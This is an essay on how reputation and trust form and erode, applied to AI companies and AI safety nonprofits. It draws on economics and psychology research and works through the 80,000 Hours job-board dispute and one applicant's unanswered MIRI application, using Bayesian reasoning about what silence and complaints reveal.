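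A cook with a good reputation therefore loses little from each small lapse, which tempts him to lapse more often. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that the lapses eventually add up and customers learn the truth. Under these conditions, nobody can forever keep a reputation for conduct he would abandon if everyone knew his motives. The economists suggest that a lasting reputation needs a continuing source of doubt. If a restaurant might change hands, for example, even its regulars stay attentive, and the cook has a reason to buy good fish.

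An AI company whose supporters already trust it may be tempted to cut corners. If managers cut a week from the testing of a model, outsiders will probably never know, and supporters will blame any resulting mishap on bad luck. The company's admirers therefore have as much reason as its critics to ask for records of what staff tested and when, and a change of chief executive is a good time to ask.

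Outsiders may also see that someone broke a promise without seeing why. *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) distinguishes a reputation for always doing the same thing from a reputation for doing what one said. In its example, a firm's costs are low half the time and high the other half. Providing good service to customers who trust it earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high, so a firm known for always providing good service earns nothing on average. If the firm instead announces each time what it will provide, and people believe it, it earns 1 when costs are low and loses nothing when they are high, because customers stay away, so it earns 0.5 on average.

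This supports companies that want freedom to change their policies, provided they announce each change before anyone relies on the old one. But the result holds only if the firm usually knows, when it makes an announcement, what it will be able to do. Fudenberg and his co-authors cite Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer that promised in 1992 to share its domestic profits with its workers. Losses at foreign businesses it had recently bought then wiped out the surplus, making the bonuses hard to pay. Honest managers who promise something that may become impossible can damage their reputation as badly as dishonest ones. If Karnofsky is right that Anthropic could not have met its old security requirements in time, those requirements were promises of this kind.

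### Inheriting a group's reputation

A person who buys a car does not know who assembled it, so she judges it by the maker's name. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1993 working paper; final version 1996) explains how such group reputations arise. Members have a reason to behave well only if outsiders see some of what each one does. Since outsiders do not see everything, the group's name also matters, and people judge a member partly by his own record and partly by the group's.

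Tirole applies this to corruption. Employers have some chance of discovering that an official has taken bribes. When most officials are honest, employers trust a newcomer enough to offer him good work, so he has reason to keep his record clean. When many are corrupt, employers suspect even a newcomer with a clean record. He then gains little from honesty, and if he is an opportunist he takes bribes, which justifies the suspicion.

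One bad year can start this cycle. Officials who took bribes that year have damaged their records, so they have less reason to stop. Employers become suspicious of everybody, and newcomers suffer for "the original sin of their elders" long after those elders have retired. A short crackdown does not restore trust, because employers need to see several clean years. Tirole presents this as an example, not a general law. *The Dynamics of Collective Reputation* (Levin, 2009) adds random changes in conditions to the model and finds that a group with a strong reputation can keep it when conditions worsen, while a group with a poor one may gain nothing when they improve.

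In 2025 a critic on LessWrong wrote that he found it hard to trust that AI safety people really cared about safety. He pointed out that Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence had all begun in the name of safety, and he thought they had greatly increased the danger. He was also reacting to Epoch AI's director, who had said he wanted AI to arrive soon enough to benefit his family and would accept some extra risk for that. The critic called this candour noble, but it made him wonder who else secretly agreed. He guessed that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three were only pretending to care about the risk of catastrophe.

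The director's candour made this critic trust other organisations less. The critic's figure of three was a rough guess, but he had specific complaints about some organisations. For example, he accused OpenAI of promising computing power to a safety team and not providing it, and Anthropic of implying that it would not push the frontier and then doing so. Others replied that the critic had misread even the director, who had put the chance that AI turns out badly for humans at 15% and could care about that risk while also caring about other things.

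Tirole notes that a car maker can protect its reputation by dismissing careless workers. Nobody can stop a company from describing its work as "AI safety", so a new nonprofit will inherit some suspicion even if its staff are honest. It can reduce that suspicion only by making its conduct easier to observe.

### Losing trust and repairing it

*Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (Slovic, 1993) argued that people lose trust more easily than they gain it. Slovic and his colleagues gave 103 college students 45 pieces of imaginary news about the management of a nuclear power plant. Bad news, such as poor record-keeping, lowered the students' trust more than good news raised it. The only good news that had a large effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists had received legal authority to shut the plant down.

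The students may have given bad news too much weight, but even a careful observer would react more strongly to bad news than to good. Suppose reliable managers keep 99% of their easy promises, failing only because of occasional mishaps, and opportunists keep 95%. Opportunists are then five times as likely as reliable managers to break a promise, but reliable managers are only 1.04 times as likely to keep one. It therefore takes about 39 kept promises to offset the evidence from one broken promise.

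Later research has complicated Slovic's finding. In *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) asked people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news overall, but people with firm opinions tended to interpret events to fit what they already believed. Among those without firm opinions, bad news still had more effect.

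Eiser and White (2006), in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*, report that news of a policy changes trust more than news of a single event, because a policy covers more of what an organisation does. They also found that a false alarm, unlike a missed danger, can increase trust in the expert who raised it. Trust can also recover quickly outside the laboratory. In Eurobarometer surveys, British trust in the people managing biotechnology's risks declined between 1996 and 1999, then rose sharply by 2002.

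How someone should respond to an accusation depends partly on its type. A competence failure is breaking a promise through disorganisation or inability, and an integrity failure is breaking it by choice. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues showed people a video of a job interview with an accountant who had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her previous job. In one version the accusation was that she had not known the rules, and in another that she had broken them deliberately to please a client. She then either apologised or denied responsibility. Apology restored more trust after the competence accusation, and denial restored more after the integrity accusation.

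The researchers suggest that people treat evidence about competence and evidence about honesty differently. An accountant who files one bad return can still be competent, so viewers believe her when she says she has learned. But they assume that only a dishonest person would cheat deliberately, and an apology confirms that she did. In a second experiment, viewers later saw evidence of her guilt or innocence. If she was guilty, it was better for her to have apologised, so a guilty person who denies the accusation is relying on nobody finding out. In later experiments in two countries, some of the same researchers found that refusing to comment was a poor response to either accusation.

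A stranger in a short video is very different from a company that people have followed for years, but the results suggest that an organisation's leaders gain by describing an integrity failure as a competence failure. Leaders therefore have a reason to say "We were disorganised" whether or not it is true, so the explanation is weak evidence unless emails or other records support it. The results also suggest why a guilty person might deny everything, although honesty would serve the public better. However, in an experiment about failed replications, people had more trust in scientists who admitted they had been wrong than in those who refused to admit it or did not comment.

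In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow tested how trust recovers after it is broken. In each round of a game, a participant could keep $6 or pass it to a partner. If passed, the money tripled to $18, and the partner decided how much to return. The researchers controlled the partner's behaviour. When the partner kept all the money at first and then returned a fair share round after round, participants began to trust him again. If he had also lied about what he would do, their trust never fully recovered within the experiment, even when he apologised, promised to change and then behaved well. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so after a lie.

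"Never" here means within one laboratory session, with small sums of money at stake. Michael Haselhuhn, Schweitzer and Alison Wood also found in 2010 that people who believed moral character can change were more willing to trust again after an apology and good behaviour. The difference between a broken promise and a lie matters to AI companies because their plans will often change for good reasons. A company that misses a deadline and says so can rebuild trust by meeting later ones. If its leaders deny ever setting the deadline, the experiment suggests that meeting later ones will not be enough.

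### Friends, staff and job boards

Most people considering joining or funding an AI safety organisation cannot study its record, so they ask someone they know. How much they learn depends on how often that person would vouch for a bad employer. If a friend recommends nine in ten good employers and six in ten bad ones, her recommendation multiplies the odds that an employer is good by only 1.5. Five friends who all got their opinion from the same employee provide no more evidence than one. Staff assurances about Anthropic's RSP probably spread from person to person this way.

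A safety researcher at Google DeepMind vouched for his colleagues in the 2025 discussion on LessWrong. He wrote that he knew many safety staff at the leading companies and would be completely shocked if half of them were not strongly motivated by reducing the risk of extinction. Some, he said, willingly gave up credit for work they thought mattered. He added that it was more reasonable to doubt the motives of senior leaders, which makes the rest of his account more believable. But his evidence concerns researchers, and an outsider cannot infer from their sincerity what executives will do.

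Insiders can also be wrong about their own situation. A critic of OpenAI said that a friend who worked there had thought hard about her job and concluded that she was doing good safety work. A few months after leaving, she was aghast at concerns she had previously dismissed. This is one second-hand story, but it is a reason to ask former employees as well as current ones.

Job boards spread reputations more widely than friends can. The nonprofit 80,000 Hours advises people on careers that might do a lot of good, and its job board lists vacancies at many organisations. In the summer of 2024, after several safety researchers left OpenAI and the company's secret non-disparagement agreements became public, critics asked 80,000 Hours to stop listing jobs there.

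The job board's manager agreed that OpenAI had shown "a significant level of manipulativeness" and said he had lost confidence that it would put safety first. He had cut OpenAI's listings to jobs in information security and direct safety work but would not remove them all. He said the board did not endorse employers and existed to help people find useful work, sometimes at organisations whose mission he disagreed with. He also argued that even a reckless company would want to stop competitors from stealing its models, and that the world would be safer if it succeeded. Each OpenAI listing linked to an article on the case for and against working at an AI company.

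Critics answered that readers would take a listing as an endorsement whatever the manager intended. As recently as February 2024, a staff member had written that working at an AI company, even outside safety, could be the best career step for some readers. One critic compared the listings to advertising a job for an environmental manager at an oil company, where the manager's good work might help the company avoid regulation. Another said 80,000 Hours seemed to rely on OpenAI's own descriptions to decide which jobs were really about safety.

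One critic thought there was a 55% chance that an OpenAI "safety" job had much to do with preventing catastrophe, and a 25% chance that it did more good than harm. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought 55% was too low for the research jobs. He pointed to recent papers by OpenAI's safety staff, and said that people who took such jobs had generally not been moved to other work against their will.

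The manager's argument is strongest for the security jobs, because applicants do not have to trust OpenAI. They need only rely on it to protect valuable property, much as Baier's customer relies on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. The argument is weaker for safety research, where an applicant has to believe that managers will let her do the work they describe and will act on what she finds. A researcher who publishes useful results may still do good if managers ignore her. Even so, 80,000 Hours could have explained the difference between security and safety research jobs beside each listing.

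The manager also said that the job board's FAQ explained the board's purpose. This was probably not enough. Once staff at 80,000 Hours knew that readers mistook listings for endorsements, they should have corrected the mistake on the listings, and a link to a general article only partly did that. Several people proposed adding a warning about OpenAI's recent conduct to the listing, which would have kept the vacancies available and told applicants what the manager himself believed.

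One of the critics, who introduced newcomers to AI safety, considered telling them not to trust 80,000 Hours until it added warnings. She thought people trusted it mainly because it had existed for a long time. The community was growing so quickly that most members were new and had never heard of the organisation's earlier mistakes. If she was right, the board could make several mistakes without losing much of its reputation, as the restaurant could with its regulars. Her first comment also shows how a bad reputation can grow. She wrote that OpenAI's whole safety team had quit, and later corrected this to only some of the team.

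### Why auditors have more to lose

Critics of AI companies sometimes contrast them with auditors, who check other firms' accounts and can go bankrupt if people stop believing them. Auditors have very little to sell except their credibility. An audit firm with 500 clients, each paying £1 million a year, would keep a £1 million fee by approving one client's false accounts. If there were a 10% chance that the fraud came out and every client left, the expected loss would be £50 million in a single year's fees.

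In 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing justice because staff had destroyed documents about its client Enron, an energy company that had collapsed in a fraud. Clients left, and the firm gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained. The case shows how severe the penalty for losing a reputation can be, although a criminal prosecution imposed much of it. The threat of that penalty did not deter Andersen's staff, so reputation does not fully control even auditors, who are still paid by the firms they check.

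An AI company has more to gain than the auditor from breaking one promise, and less to lose. Its customers mostly pay for models that write good code or answer questions well. If its managers break a promise to test whether a model can help people make weapons, the likely victims are people who aren't its customers, and the lapse may stay hidden unless a disaster follows. A customer who does hear of it can punish the company only by switching to a rival, which may have a worse record or a less useful model.

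An OpenAI employee rejected the comparison when a critic made it on LessWrong. He did not think OpenAI or Anthropic was untrustworthy. He said it made sense for leaders to change their views in a field where everyone keeps learning, and that staff at OpenAI felt a heavy responsibility for users' data. His claim about data is plausible, partly because concern for reputation should be most effective at making companies protect it. A paying business customer whose confidential files leak will probably find out and can move to a competitor. One should therefore expect AI companies to keep their promises about customers' data more reliably than their promises about catastrophic risk, and a good record on data is only weak evidence about how they will act on catastrophic risk.

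Researchers have more power over AI companies than most customers do. Few people can train the most advanced models or test them properly, and some of these researchers turn down jobs because of how a company has behaved. That gives friends' recommendations and job boards outsized influence. A company that might lose ten such researchers for breaking a safety promise has a reason to keep it, but only if the researchers would hear about the breach.

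## What one applicant's experience can show

Researchers deciding where to work may hear how an organisation behaves from one unhappy applicant. Viktoriya Malyasova, for example, tried to get a programming job at MIRI in 2020 and wrote about it twice on LessWrong. The promise at issue was only to contact her again. But people at MIRI answered her first post, and MIRI published a good deal about its troubles at the time, so outsiders can check parts of the story.

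### What happened

Malyasova, a programmer living in Russia, applied on 26 February 2020 to be a software engineer at MIRI, hoping to become a researcher there later. The first stage was a multiple-choice test from Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers for employers. A week after she took it, Triplebyte wrote that she had done "particularly well" and could skip to the last stage of its own process, which matched people with other technology companies. She took this to mean she had passed. The same day, MIRI's recruiter rejected her without giving a reason, but sent a list of tasks that could get her reconsidered.

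Each task looked like about a week's work. The deadline for the H-1B, a US work visa, was close, and she could have spent the week applying to other American companies. She badly wanted to leave Russia, where she believed her taxes were paying for war in Ukraine. She chose MIRI and worked through eight chapters of exercises in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When she sent them in, she reminded the recruiter of the deadline. By her account, he said she had impressed him and he would get back to her about next steps. The deadline passed and she had not heard from him. She later discovered that MIRI could probably have applied for her visa at any time of year, which nobody had told her.

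About two months later, the recruiter wrote that COVID had disrupted MIRI's hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. She asked whether MIRI sponsored green cards, which give permanent residence. He wasn't sure, and he did not reply when she asked who would know.

As the 2021 visa deadline approached, she tried to reach him again and failed. A friend had told her that he no longer worked at MIRI. She reapplied and got an automatic reply from him with a link to the test she had already taken. In February she asked on LessWrong whether he still worked there and why MIRI's website advertised jobs if it wasn't hiring.

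Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, replied that she was not an official spokesperson but could explain some of it. She said the pandemic had slowed hiring, except for a few niche jobs that people could do remotely or start without the in-person internships MIRI often used. Some research programmes were also regrouping and hiring less for reasons unrelated to the pandemic. She knew of three recent hires, all in niche jobs, and admitted that staff had been putting off updating the advertisements. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed with her. He said he had changed the website to mention the pandemic and the rethink of strategy, and had confirmed that the recruiter was still responsible for contacting people after the pandemic. The recruiter wrote that he still processed MIRI's applications.

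Malyasova says the recruiter then gave her general advice about finding work in AI safety. Salamon offered to talk to her but did not answer a direct message or an email. Malyasova found a machine-learning job in Germany and later moved to the United States. Bensinger told her that the pandemic was over for practical purposes, but when she published her complaint three months later, in 2022, still nobody had contacted her about the job. A former MIRI employee who had shared the recruiting work replied at length. None of the replies appears to have been made on MIRI's behalf.

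### Four explanations for the silence

The recruiter may have meant to contact her and lost track. Or he may have sincerely expected hiring to resume, but MIRI's leaders then decided they no longer needed programmers. Malyasova suspects a polite excuse. She thinks MIRI already had all the programmers it wanted by the end of February 2020, that its standard rejection letter happened to include the list of tasks, and that it became awkward to reject her once she had done one. "Fortunately," she writes, "COVID was there to take the blame." The harshest possibility is that people at MIRI habitually misled outsiders.

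She would hear nothing under all four explanations, so the lack of a reply is not enough to distinguish between them. They differ in what other evidence we would expect to find.

| Explanation | What else it predicts | What the record shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disorganisation | Lapses that gained MIRI nothing; other applicants waiting too | Outdated advertisements; a former employee says some applicants never got replies |
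| A sincere forecast that failed | A change of plan after spring 2020 | MIRI announced one in December 2020 |
| A polite excuse | Signs that the pandemic was not the real obstacle | Three hires during the pandemic, though in other kinds of job |
| A habit of misleading people | One-sided accounts to other audiences, especially donors | MIRI told donors that its main research had largely failed |

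The change of plan is the best-documented of these facts. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), published two months before Malyasova's question, Soares wrote that the research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", and that MIRI was regrouping and looking for new plans. Some staff were leaving because the new direction would not suit them. Money was not the obstacle, since MIRI expected to spend slightly over $7.4 million that year, the top of the range it had forecast. So by the end of 2020 MIRI had a good reason not to hire programmers and had made it public.

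The update doesn't show what the recruiter believed in the spring. Malyasova's theory remains possible, because MIRI had already said in December 2019 that its concrete results were disappointing, and someone there may have doubted the need for more programmers before she applied.

She also argued that COVID could not explain a year's delay, because many technology companies kept working and MIRI itself hired three people. MIRI's researchers had moved to more rural areas in March 2020 and were largely happy with how they worked there. But recruiting programmers may have been harder than working remotely with existing colleagues. Another applicant described the same process as the Triplebyte test, two hour-long calls with a researcher and then an in-person workshop. MIRI could have hired an assistant for one researcher even if it could not hold such a workshop.

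The former employee's comments make disorganisation more likely, but also harder to distinguish from an excuse. Staff recorded applications in a task-tracking system, but nobody checked how long applicants waited or how many got an answer. He found it easy enough to reject people but hard to decide whether to, and those who fitted no obvious category could wait a long time. Partly because he hasn't made up his mind, a recruiter in that position might tell a borderline programmer that she is on a list. That wouldn't be a lie, but she would probably overestimate her chances. The former employee said he would now tell such people that they were on a waiting list and had about a 90% chance of being rejected.

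Malyasova explained why even a plain rejection would have been kinder. An applicant whom MIRI rejects can apply again six months later, but it is hard to reapply after being asked to wait, because doing so suggests that the applicant either ignores instructions or doesn't believe what she was told.

A habit of misleading people is the explanation that fits the record worst. Salamon volunteered to a stranger that the pandemic was only half the reason. MIRI told its donors about the failed research at the time of year when it would normally have asked them for money, and it held no formal fundraiser that winter. Some evidence for such a habit comes from Malyasova, who remembers that the revised job advertisement gave COVID as the only reason and later said the recruiter would get back to applicants after the pandemic. Bensinger, however, said he had given both reasons on the website. If the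 advertisement did omit the change of strategy, an applicant who read nothing else would have been left too hopeful.

On this evidence, I think a failed forecast combined with disorganisation is the most likely explanation, though a polite excuse remains possible. MIRI's staff could narrow down the explanations by saying whether they ever contacted anyone else on the list. If they did, they probably lost track of Malyasova, and if they contacted nobody, the plan to resume hiring had probably lapsed.

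### Whether her theory predicted events better

Malyasova's more ambitious argument rests on a theory she says she formed in spring 2020: that COVID explained at most two months of the delay, and that MIRI wanted people with new research ideas, not programmers. Her theory implied that MIRI would not resume hiring programmers after the pandemic and would never get back to her, while MIRI's explanation implied the opposite. "Then all my predictions came true," she wrote.

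A theory that makes risky predictions and gets them right deserves some credit. Malyasova seems to have been right about what MIRI wanted. By 2022 its staff were saying on LessWrong that they were looking for people with promising new ideas and for executives who could run large projects independently. They suggested that others try Redwood Research, another nonprofit, which was "much more hungry for engineers". An applicant who relied on MIRI's job page would have understood what it wanted less well than she did.

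But her theory combines two claims: that MIRI did not need programmers, and that the recruiter knew this in spring 2020 and used COVID as an excuse. Later events support the first claim but are little evidence for or against the second, because the outcome would have been the same if the recruiter had made a sincere forecast that turned out to be wrong.

Some invented figures show the difference. Suppose that if the recruiter was making an excuse, there was a 90% chance that MIRI would hire no more programmers and never contact her. If the pandemic was the only obstacle and MIRI's records were in good order, the chance was 10%. The outcome then favours her theory by 9 to 1. But if the recruiter was sincere and MIRI's plans later changed, the chance might have been 80%. Compared with that explanation, the ratio is only 9 to 8, so the outcome is hardly any evidence for her theory.

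Her two predictions also provide little more evidence than one would, because if staff have stopped hiring programmers, they have no vacancy to tell her about. By February 2021, MIRI's explanation was no longer the one she says she tested. Salamon and Bensinger had both mentioned the change of strategy, which made hiring less likely to resume when the pandemic ended.

A smaller difficulty is timing, since Malyasova's 2021 post does not mention the theory. In it she wrote that she was confused and asked whether MIRI was hiring. She may well have had the theory in mind and been too polite to state it, but people also tend to remember the hunches that turned out to be right. A dated note from spring 2020 would make the prediction more impressive.

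### How much one silence should change a belief

Suppose an observer starts with a 10% probability, or odds of 1 to 9, that an organisation's staff habitually mislead people. Suppose such an organisation would leave an applicant like Malyasova without an answer 80% of the time, compared with 50% for an honest but disorganised one. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.5, or 1.6, so the odds become 1.6 to 9, a probability of about 15%.

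So the observer should think somewhat worse of the organisation but still believe it is probably honest. The result depends mainly on how often honest organisations fail to reply.

| How often honest organisations go silent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of habitual misleading, starting from 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 23% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 15% |
| 70% | 1.1 | 11% |

An organisation's failure to answer one applicant would be alarming if nearly every honest employer answered nearly every applicant, but it is barely informative if most of them routinely fail to reply. An angry applicant may overlook this because she knows what the organisation did to her but has little idea what happened to people who applied elsewhere.

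The most useful data come from universities. In *A survey-based analysis of the academic job market*, Fernandes, Sarabipour and colleagues (2020) surveyed 317 early-career researchers who applied for academic jobs in 2018 and 2019. One applied for 250 jobs and received 30 rejections. Together, the researchers sent 7,644 applications. They heard nothing back from 4,365 (57%), and received 2,920 formal rejections and 359 offers. These figures add up to exactly 7,644, so the 57% seems to include every application that ended in neither an offer nor a rejection, even if the applicant had an interview or withdrew. The respondents were also unusually successful, with 58% getting at least one offer, and less successful applicants may have heard nothing more often.

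If a tenth of employers mislead people and go silent 80% of the time, the others would have to go silent about 54% of the time to produce an overall rate of 57%. A figure of about 50% for honest organisations is reasonably close to that.

Surveys of job seekers give similar-looking figures, but they measure the share of people who have met silence, and most people apply for many jobs. *Job seekers aren't imagining things* (Burleigh, 2026) reports a survey in which 53% said an employer had stopped replying to them within the past year, up from 38% in 2024. Fortune (2025) cites another in which 61% said this had happened after an interview. *More than half of ghosted candidates make the employer pay* (Everaers, 2026) reports that 64.6% of more than a thousand applicants at 120 employers had at some point applied for a job and heard nothing. Someone who applies to twenty employers, each with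 a 5% chance of going silent, has a 64% chance of meeting silence at least once. The surveys are therefore compatible with a base rate far below 50%.

Hiring has also changed since 2020. Axios (2026) reports that recruiters now process about 291 applications for each person they hire, up from roughly 100 in early 2021, partly because AI has made applying easier. Recent figures may therefore make silence from an employer look more normal than it was when Malyasova applied.

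Her case also differs from most of those in the surveys. She had completed a long task, and the recruiter had said he would be in touch. The nearest figure comes from a survey by iHire, a recruitment company, in which 9% of job seekers said an employer had gone silent after they completed a skills assessment. That is again a share of people, and those surveyed include many who never took an assessment. None of these surveys measures how often employers go silent after promising to get in touch. Honest organisations should break such promises less often than they ignore ordinary applications. If they break them 30% of the time, the observer's estimate rises to 23% instead of 15%.

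An 80% chance of going silent may be too high for an organisation that habitually misleads people. Staff who wanted to keep up appearances could have sent Malyasova a friendly note about opportunities later in the year. If misleading and honest organisations were equally likely to go silent, her experience would provide no evidence about honesty.

### Three silences, or one neglected inbox

Now suppose two more applicants report the same thing. If the three cases are independent, the observer multiplies the odds by 1.6 three times. They become about 4.1 to 9, and the chance of habitual misleading rises from 10% to about 31%.

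But if all three emails went to one inbox that nobody was reading, the silences have a single cause, and the observer should keep her estimate at about 15%. She does learn from the extra complaints that more people were affected, which matters for deciding how seriously the organisation should take the problem.

MIRI's recruiting seems to have been closer to this second case. The former employee said that many people for whom staff had no standard reply probably waited a long time or never heard back. A dozen complaints from those years could therefore have the same cause as Malyasova's.

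The same caution applies within her own story. She heard nothing before the visa deadline, after her question about green cards and after the pandemic, and each time she was waiting for the same recruiter. Salamon's failure to answer was a separate lapse, but Salamon had offered a conversation in her own name, and Malyasova emailed her at an address outside MIRI. Malyasova attributes the lapse to Salamon being busy. She now follows up three times as a rule and says she always gets through.

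### Why people react more strongly

Most applicants lower their opinion of a silent employer by much more than five percentage points. Clemson University's *Ghosting Job Candidates Can Haunt Employers, Clemson Research Finds* describes research by Philip Roth and colleagues, whose larger study surveyed 390 American professionals. When employers went silent after an in-person interview, applicants thought much worse of them and were much less willing to apply again. Roth called the effects "far stronger than I thought they would be" and found little sign that they faded with time. HR Reporter's *Nearly half of candidates won’t reapply after being ghosted* describes a survey in which 42% said that silence would make them trust a company less, and only 17% said it would not affect how they saw or treated it.

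These reactions may still be reasonable, because the calculation above concerns only whether an organisation misleads people. An applicant who spent a week on a task knows first-hand that nobody took five minutes to answer her. She can resent that, or work somewhere else, without deciding whether the organisation is honest.

It is less reasonable to hold one employer's silence against another. Everaers found that 61% of people who had met with silence more than once went on to do something that could hurt an employer, such as complaining to friends or refusing to apply there again, compared with 49% of those who had met with it once. He concludes that applicants stop giving the benefit of the doubt the second time. If the second silence comes from a different employer, applicants should infer that silence is common and treat it as weaker evidence about either one, even though their growing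 anger is understandable.

### Whether MIRI owed her a reply

A commenter sympathised with Malyasova but did not think that failing to get back to someone was as bad as breaking a promise. The commenter, who had just answered a message two weeks late, said that most competent and reliable people they knew were behind on their email.

This is a fair defence of someone who never answers an ordinary application, since in most places applicants are not entitled to a reply. But Malyasova's claim rests on what the recruiter told her. She gives his message in slightly different forms. In one, he had put her on a list of people to contact, and in another, MIRI had promised to contact her. Even the first, which only describes something he had done, seems to me a small promise. She had done a week's work at his suggestion and had told him about her visa deadline, so he must have known that she would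 expect to hear from him, and the only purpose of such a list is to contact the people on it.

It is less clear whether MIRI broke the promise, because the promise depended on hiring starting again. If MIRI never went back to recruiting programmers, the time to contact Malyasova may never have come. In that case its staff still had the weaker duty Scanlon described, to warn people who were relying on an expectation that had become false. A two-line email to everyone on the list in early 2021 would have been enough. Salamon's public answer gave Malyasova part of that warning, but Bensinger's reply partly undid it by confirming that the recruiter would still contact people after the pandemic.

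Commenters also argued about whether she was holding MIRI to the standards of a large company. One said that in a small organisation a single person does work that a large firm divides among many, so old advertisements stay up and simple tests take a week to mark. Another replied that the largest technology companies, despite their specialists and software, are also notorious for giving applicants outdated information about immigration and leaving them waiting for months. The second commenter wondered whether this was a defence of MIRI or a criticism.

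Many honest employers also keep applicants waiting, so MIRI's delay is weak evidence that it was unusually dishonest. The same goes for the outdated advertisements. Burleigh cites a 2024 survey in which 81% of recruiters said that their employers advertised jobs that did not exist or were already filled. But this doesn't excuse MIRI for leaving her to wait, because her week was worth just as much to her however other employers behaved.

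The Government of Ontario's *Requirements related to publicly advertised job postings* explains a law that took effect on 1 January 2026 and entitles some applicants to an answer. An employer who interviews someone for an advertised job must tell them within 45 days whether it has made a decision, and a text message is enough. The law exempts employers with fewer than 25 staff, which supports the commenter's point about small organisations. It also does not cover screening before an interview, so an applicant who had only taken a test and completed a task would probably have no claim.

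### Whether small failures predict large ones

A donor or researcher who reads Malyasova's story may care less about recruiting than about whether people who forget to send an email will also break a promise that matters, which depends on why they forgot.

If the cause was disorganisation, she should expect more trouble of the same kind, but perhaps only in the same part of the organisation. The former employee thought that MIRI's operations staff were unusually good compared with those of similar organisations, but said that most of them were not in charge of recruiting. MIRI was short of managers, and its main recruiter also did technical work. He thought that slow replies may have lost MIRI some good candidates, but he was not sure that giving the recruiter more time to answer people would have been worthwhile. This fits Mayer and colleagues' view that ability is specific to a domain,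 which would make slow replies to applicants weak evidence about whether MIRI's accounts are in order.

The neglected promise is slightly odd evidence of dishonesty, because an opportunist building a reputation to exploit later would keep promises that take little effort, and few take less than this one. Indifference to people who have no power would explain the silence better. Malyasova was unknown, abroad and in need of a visa. An organisation's staff have less to fear from the opinion of someone like her than from a large donor's, so how they treat her can reveal more.

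Her evidence on that point is mixed. Several people answered when she asked in public, but most of her private messages went unanswered. Staff who cared only about appearances would behave like that, but so would busy people who had forgotten something until a public post reminded them.

Even someone who takes the dishonest explanation seriously should not change her forecast much. Suppose organisations that habitually mislead people would break an important promise half the time, and others a tenth of the time. If there is a 10% chance that an organisation habitually misleads people, there is a 14% chance that it would break the promise. Raising the 10% to 15% raises the chance of a broken promise only to 16%.

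Disorganisation is more worrying when a large promise depends on routine work. A company's managers may promise to retest their models every few months, and could then fail to do it the way MIRI's recruiters failed to answer people, by recording each task but never checking which ones are overdue. Someone worried about this would learn more by asking the company who does the checking than by collecting more stories about unanswered applications.

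### When the person who promised has left

Malyasova had heard that the recruiter had left MIRI, which was only partly true. According to Salamon, he had mostly stopped working there but still did some contracting, which she thought included handling applications. He could therefore have written to Malyasova himself.

MIRI would have owed her the message even if he had left completely, because he was writing as its recruiter about a job there, and the list existed for MIRI's benefit. Similarly, under Ontario law, an employer may ask a recruiting firm to tell applicants about a decision, but the employer remains responsible if the firm fails to. Salamon, however, had said that she held no official role in hiring, so she alone was responsible for keeping her offer to talk.

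A recruiter who leaves also has a duty to tell his successor what he has promised applicants, since otherwise nobody at the organisation may know. The former employee says that someone else took over the inbox he had been handling when he left MIRI. The new person then has the old messages but doesn't know which applicants are still waiting, and she may have hundreds of newer messages to read first. With a short list of names and promises, she could keep each promise or write to say that MIRI no longer could. Malyasova wrote that even a message saying MIRI no longer needed programmers would have let her trust it "at least a little bit".

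## Which experiences become public and which do not

Most people who apply to an AI safety organisation never write about it. Viktoriya Malyasova wrote about her experience after seeing a MIRI employee ask how to improve hiring, partly because her earlier, milder complaints had achieved little. An applicant whom MIRI had rejected politely within a week would have had nothing to report. A selection effect therefore distorts public accounts, because people are more likely to report some experiences than others.

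### How a few posts mislead

Suppose 1,000 people apply to an organisation and its staff treat 20 of them badly. If one in five of those 20 posts about the experience online, and one in 500 of the other 980 does, there will be four bad accounts and about two others. Two thirds of the public accounts are then bad, although staff treated only 2% of applicants badly.

| Applicants treated badly, out of 1,000 | Bad accounts | Other accounts | Share of accounts that are bad |
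| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 20 | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 100 | 20 | 2 | 92% |

The share of accounts that are bad is a poor guide to how often staff treat people badly. Between the second and third rows, the true rate rises fivefold, but the share rises only from 67% to 92%. The number of bad accounts also rises fivefold, so it is a better guide if the reader knows roughly how many people applied.

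The number of applicants also determines how much evidence a single complaint provides. If staff at a large employer treat 20 of 1,000 applicants badly, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 will post, so one complaint is almost no evidence against the employer. One complaint is stronger evidence against a nonprofit with 50 applicants. If its staff treat 2% of them badly, or one person, the chance of a complaint is 20%. If they treat 10% badly, or five people, the chance is 67%, which is 3.4 times as high.

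### What research on employer reviews found

These posting rates are invented, but economists have studied how people decide whether to review an employer. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* (Marinescu, Klein and colleagues, 2018) used data from Glassdoor, a website where people give employers between one and five stars. A new visitor who has looked at three items, such as salaries or reviews, has to contribute something before seeing more. The researchers compared reviews written because of this rule with reviews posted unprompted. Their sample contained 188,623 reviews of current employers in the United States from 2013 to 2016.

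After adjusting for differences between the reviewers, unprompted reviews were 1.4 percentage points more likely than other reviews to give one star and 4.3 points more likely to give five. The average differed by only 0.035 stars, but this was enough to change how some industries ranked. Advertising and marketing ranked above consulting in the unprompted reviews and below it in the others.

People who met the rule could still leave the site, so even their reviews may not represent all employees. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with 639 employed people, paying each 20 cents for a short online survey. They required some to rate their employer and let others decline. Without any further incentive, voluntary ratings averaged 0.6 stars lower than compulsory ones.

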